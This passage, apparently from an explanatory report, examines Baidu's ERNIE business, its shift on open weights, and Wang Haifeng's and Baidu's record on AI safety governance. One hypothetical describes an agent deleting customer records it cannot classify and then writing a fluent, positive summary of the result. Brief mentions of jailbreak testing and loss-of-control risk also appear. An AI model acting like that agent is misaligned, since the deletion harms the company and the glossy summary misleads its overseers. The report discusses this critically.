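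Baidu had reasons for putting ERNIE inside search. 任 reported a securities firm's estimate that Doubao's free service cost between 132 and 240 million yuan a day, and a successful separate app might have drawn users away from Baidu's own search engine. The choice does little to weaken Wang's claim that one base can serve many products, since a search assistant is one of those products. But ERNIE's use within search is weaker evidence that people prefer it, because most of those users did not go looking for it.

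Revenue is a harder test, since a company has to pay for what it uses. In the third quarter of 2026, Baidu's AI businesses brought in 13.2 billion yuan, 37 percent more than a year earlier and about 53 percent of the company's general business. The total has three parts:

| Source of AI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Billion yuan | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 8.2 | up 94% |
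| AI applications | 2.6 | roughly flat |
| AI-based marketing | 2.4 | down 15% |

The growth all came from cloud infrastructure, where revenue from renting out graphics processors, the chips that train and run models, rose by 191 percent, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). Applications, which include Baidu's document library and online storage, had also been flat in the first quarter, according to RTTNews' *Baidu Q1 Profit Drops, AI Revenues Rise*. Companies are buying AI on an industrial scale. But customers who rent processors may be running anyone's models on them, so this revenue is better evidence for Wang's general view than for ERNIE's place in it.

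The Baidu revenue closest to his foundry idea comes from outside customers, who pay by the token to use models on the Qianfan platform. This revenue rose by 1,159 percent in a year, but Baidu did not give the amount, so the business may still be small. In May 2026 Li proposed "daily active agents" as the measure of success instead of token consumption, which he said measures only the cost of computing, according to Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026).

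### Open framework, closed models, open models

PaddlePaddle has been open source since 2016. This fits the factory argument because a standard is only useful if many people adopt it, and outside developers can adapt an open framework to new chips or add models to its library. In 2023 Wang extended the idea with 星河, an online community where developers could share and build on large models.

For years this openness did not extend to the weights of Baidu's best models. In April 2024 Li said that open models would fall further and further behind. He argued that they do not improve through many people's contributions, as open software such as Linux does, and that a closed model costs less to run for the same quality. Wang's open framework is consistent with Li's closed models because outsiders can read and repair a framework's code, but few of them have the data and computing power to improve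 a large model. The combination also suited Baidu commercially, since the free framework could attract customers for the paid models.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 reasoning model with open weights, and the model succeeded worldwide. In February Baidu announced that it would open ERNIE 4.5. Li told investors that the company had learned from DeepSeek how much opening the best models helps adoption. He had predicted less than a year earlier that open models would fall behind, so DeepSeek's success is by far the most likely reason for the change.

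Baidu released the ERNIE 4.5 weights on 30 June 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the models as long as they keep the legal notices. It did not release the training data. Baidu published the weights in separate formats for PaddlePaddle and PyTorch, the rival framework that began at Meta. This was sensible because many developers work in PyTorch, but it suggests that PaddlePaddle is not yet the common standard that Wang's argument requires.

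Baidu has not consistently opened its later flagship models. ERNIE 5.0 and 5.1 seem to have stayed closed. Baidu did open ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, but "Flash" usually means the faster, cheaper model in a family, so it is unclear whether Baidu will open its largest models again.

Open weights also change how the foundry earns money. A chip designer has to go back to the factory for every batch, but a company that has downloaded ERNIE can run it on anyone's machines. Baidu then earns money only if the company rents Baidu's machines.

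## What has he said and done about AI safety and governance?

Wang has said much less in public about the dangers of large models than about their uses, and his reported remarks on governance are short and general. Baidu's role is easier to trace. The company signed an industry pledge, helped write standards and works under Chinese rules that require checks before a chatbot is released to the public. Wang also co-wrote a research paper that gives a precise technical definition of "controllable", a word Baidu uses in its statements on safety.

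### His statements, and some that are not his

In 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil-society groups. According to the Partnership's announcement, Baidu believes developers should ensure the "safety and controllability" (安全性及可控性) of AI. The announcement's example is self-driving cars, so 安全 probably means mainly that the cars don't hurt anyone. Ya-Qin Zhang, then Baidu's president, said on the company's behalf that safety, fairness and transparency should not be an afterthought.

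At about the same time, Wang gave an interview to the World Intellectual Property Organization, published as *A Chinese Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. Asked about the challenges of AI, he named learning from small samples with little energy, combining different techniques, and fitting AI into hardware and businesses. He mentioned no safety risks, but the interviewer asked about patents, research and business and never about safety, so his answers don't show that he thought it unimportant.

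Robin Li was more direct in March 2019, when he submitted a proposal on AI ethics to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body he belonged to. He wanted the government to bring together experts, companies, users and the public to study the subject. According to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019), he also said people need not worry about AI dominating humans, because the technology had not reached that point and never would. Wang does not seem to have made such a prediction.

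In January 2023, the institute Wang headed published a list of ten technology trends, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *Baidu Research Unveils Top 10 Tech Trends for 2023*. Two of them concern risk. To address data leaks, "privacy computing" would let organisations use each other's data while protecting it. Explainable AI, which addresses systems that users can't understand or trust, would make "reliable and controllable technology a new competitive advantage". However, Wang's own quotation in the list is about AI becoming easier to apply.

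His best opportunity to speak about governance came in October 2024, when he attended the opening of the World Science and Development Forum in Beijing and a special session on AI governance and international trust. In Baidu Tech Salon's account, he talks about agents, general AI, Nobel Prizes and the uses of ERNIE, and turns to governance only at the end. He says there that AI development should put people first, follow the principle of "AI for good" and be driven by innovation, but he names no particular risk and proposes no remedy.

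The first two phrases are official language. They also open the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. His closing line therefore shows that he publicly endorsed the official position, but it gives hardly any indication of which dangers worry him. The account is a condensed version of Baidu's own, so he may have said more in the session.

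Wang does not seem to have discussed a specific danger in any later speech on the public record, at WAIC or elsewhere. He came closest in his technical talks, which covered human feedback and retrieval augmentation, methods that can reduce harmful and false answers. Whether he is a deputy to the National People's Congress is also unconfirmed. Baidu's biography lists his engineering centre and his positions in learned societies but no seat in the legislature, and no official list of deputies or state-media report appears to settle the question.

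### What "credible" and "controllable" meant in 2021

*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) treats these ideas more precisely than anything else with Wang's name on it. Wang Haifeng is again the last author. The Titan model had 260 billion parameters, 26 times as many as ERNIE 3.0. The team wanted to fix two faults of large models: their text often disagreed with the facts, and users had little control over it.

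To make the text "credible", the team trained Titan to tell real writing from machine writing. They took two million natural paragraphs as real examples. For the false ones, they gave the older ERNIE 3.0 the first one to three sentences of a paragraph and let it write the rest. Titan then estimated the probability that each text was real or generated, and training minimised this quantity, summed over the examples:

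loss = −log P(correct label)

If Titan gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. After training, Titan can write several answers, rank them by how real they look and discard the worst.

This filter can catch repetition, clumsy sentences and contradictions. But it learns to judge whether a text resembles human writing, regardless of whether it is true, so a false forum post by a person counts as real and a correct sentence from ERNIE 3.0 counts as generated. Titan also learned from its predecessor's mistakes, which may differ from its own.

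"Controllable" meant that users could set five attributes of a text: genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length. Other software labelled the training texts with these attributes. Titan trained with the labels placed before the text in about half the cases and on the text alone in the rest, so that it would not depend on the labels. Given the keywords "Beijing" and "winter", it recommended boiled mutton when the genre was question-and-answer, and wrote about a creaking windmill in the south of the city when the genre was a novel.

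Sun and colleagues tested control mainly with examples of this kind. They also found that requesting longer texts produced longer texts. The experiment that isolated the credibility task's effect used a small model and found that the task sped up pretraining, but that doesn't show that it made the answers more truthful.

The broader test used 467 prompts the team collected by hand. Human raters scored each answer from 0 to 2 for coherence and fluency, and also for accuracy on the four kinds of task below. An accuracy score of 1 meant "partly correct".

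| Task | Prompts | Coherence | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 30 | 1.97 | 1.77 | 1.30 |
| Reasoning | 30 | 1.90 | 1.93 | 0.37 |
| Explaining a term | 30 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Finding the term for a definition | 28 | 1.64 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Average over all 13 kinds of task | 467 | 1.69 | 1.53 | 1.09 |

Titan beat ERNIE 3.0 on all three averages (1.56, 1.26 and 0.88), but it was a far larger model, so the credibility training may have contributed little. On the reasoning prompts, Titan's answers were almost perfectly fluent but mostly wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better, scoring 0.30 for accuracy on the same prompts. A filter for natural-looking text is of little use against such errors.

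Aligning an agent's goals is a different problem. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent deletes every record it can't classify, then writes a fluent, positive summary of the right length. The summary would meet Titan's standards for credible and controllable text, even though the agent had deleted customer records. An aligned agent does what people want at each step, including where nobody thought to give an instruction. The Titan paper reasonably leaves this out, since Titan only produced text. Baidu's later training of agents on preferences about decisions comes closer to addressing it.

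### The rules he worked under

China regulated public chatbots while Wang was in charge of one. Its July 2023 interim measures on generative AI require developers to register chatbots and image generators with the government before offering them to the public. The process resembles licensing and includes tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, according to *2024 in Review* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The government had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

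ERNIE Bot was among the first chatbots to pass the government's check before general release. Baidu restricted access after the March launch and opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August 2023, once it had approval. Outsiders can learn little from the check about how safe the model is, because the results are not public and a test of what a chatbot writes is weak evidence of what an agent might do.

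In February 2024 TC260 published more exact basic security requirements for generative AI, which have since become a national standard. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. These rules deal mostly with harmful content and deception of the public, and a technology chief could meet them without taking a position on whether advanced AI might escape human control.

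Chinese officials have since paid more attention to that danger. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, in September 2026 the AI regulator flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, and TC260 issued version 3.0 of its framework. Wang was no longer in charge of Baidu's models by then.

Baidu had also contributed to nearly 100 AI safety and ethics standards by early 2023, according to a company release reposted in finanzen.at's *Baidu.com Aktie*. "Contributed" could mean anything from drafting a standard to sending comments on it. Li again spoke more concretely than Wang in public, calling in June 2023 for laws, ethical standards, and mechanisms that allow experiments and correct mistakes, according to China Daily's *Building secure, trusted AI* (2023).

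### What Baidu promised

Baidu was not among the first companies to sign the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which leading AI developers made voluntary promises about severe risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company among those first signatories, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, and the Carnegie Endowment cautions that their absence didn't necessarily mean a lack of interest.

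Seven months later, Baidu was one of the first 17 companies to sign a Chinese pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signers promise to appoint someone responsible for 安全 and to have experts attack each model before its release or update (red-teaming). They also promise to guard against poisoned training data and leaks of users' data, tell the public about a model's limitations, and study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. These commitments cover a much wider range of risks than Wang is reported to have discussed.

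The pledge is weak on enforcement. Companies set their own risk baselines, and the text gives no level of danger at which they must stop development or withhold a model. A revised version presented at WAIC in July 2025 added international cooperation and replaced the passage on uncontrollable elements with one on misuse in high-risk settings. That replacement is a slightly odd step backwards given how quickly agents were spreading. It is unclear whether Baidu signed the revision.

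The list of signers names only companies. Wang ran ERNIE in December 2024, so his organisation would presumably have had to do much of the promised testing, but there is no evidence that he shaped the text or was the person responsible for 安全 (safety or security). There is also no evidence that he has personally signed an international statement on AI risk.

### What Baidu discloses, and what others have tested

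Baidu promised to be open about its safety measures, but its main publication on ERNIE 5.0 contains little about them. According to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, filters removed "unsafe content" from the pretraining data. The ERNIE team doesn't define the term there or say how much was removed. After pretraining, they applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a "verifier" system that scored the answers. The evaluation chapter has sections on language, vision and audio, but none on safety.

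The paper therefore doesn't show how often ERNIE 5.0 refuses dangerous requests or how easily a user can trick it. As the first-listed contributor, Wang shares some responsibility for this omission. The omission doesn't mean that Baidu skipped the tests. The registration rules require some, and the pledge lets companies inform the public through other documents, such as service agreements.

Outside tests haven't filled the gap. The broadest Chinese effort is Concordia AI's monitoring platform, which in 2025 compared models from 15 developers on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The published summary, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, names several Chinese model families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Tencent's Hunyuan, but doesn't mention Baidu or ERNIE.

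The general results are still a reason not to assume ERNIE's safeguards work. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 40 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of the prompts. In a test with 31 methods of getting around safeguards, only 40 percent scored above 80 out of 100. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe, and Baidu's recent flagships are reasoning models. By May 2026, Concordia AI was reporting that protection against misuse had improved across the industry while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

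The public record suggests, though only weakly, that Wang sees safety as a matter of reliable products and compliance with the rules. Titan's "credible" text was text that read well, reliability appeared as a selling point in the 2023 trends list, and his closing line in 2024 repeated official language. Most of this is the work of teams or institutions, and an executive's speech at a forum is a poor guide to what the company's engineers test.

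Chinese companies also have less reason to publicise such work. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), but noted that it scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture. It added that Chinese companies depend less on self-governance because China already regulates advanced AI. This is a fair defence of Wang's silence but a weaker one of Baidu's, because Baidu promised in 2024 to disclose its safety measures. Outsiders would learn more from published red-team results for even one ERNIE model than they have from any of Wang's speeches.
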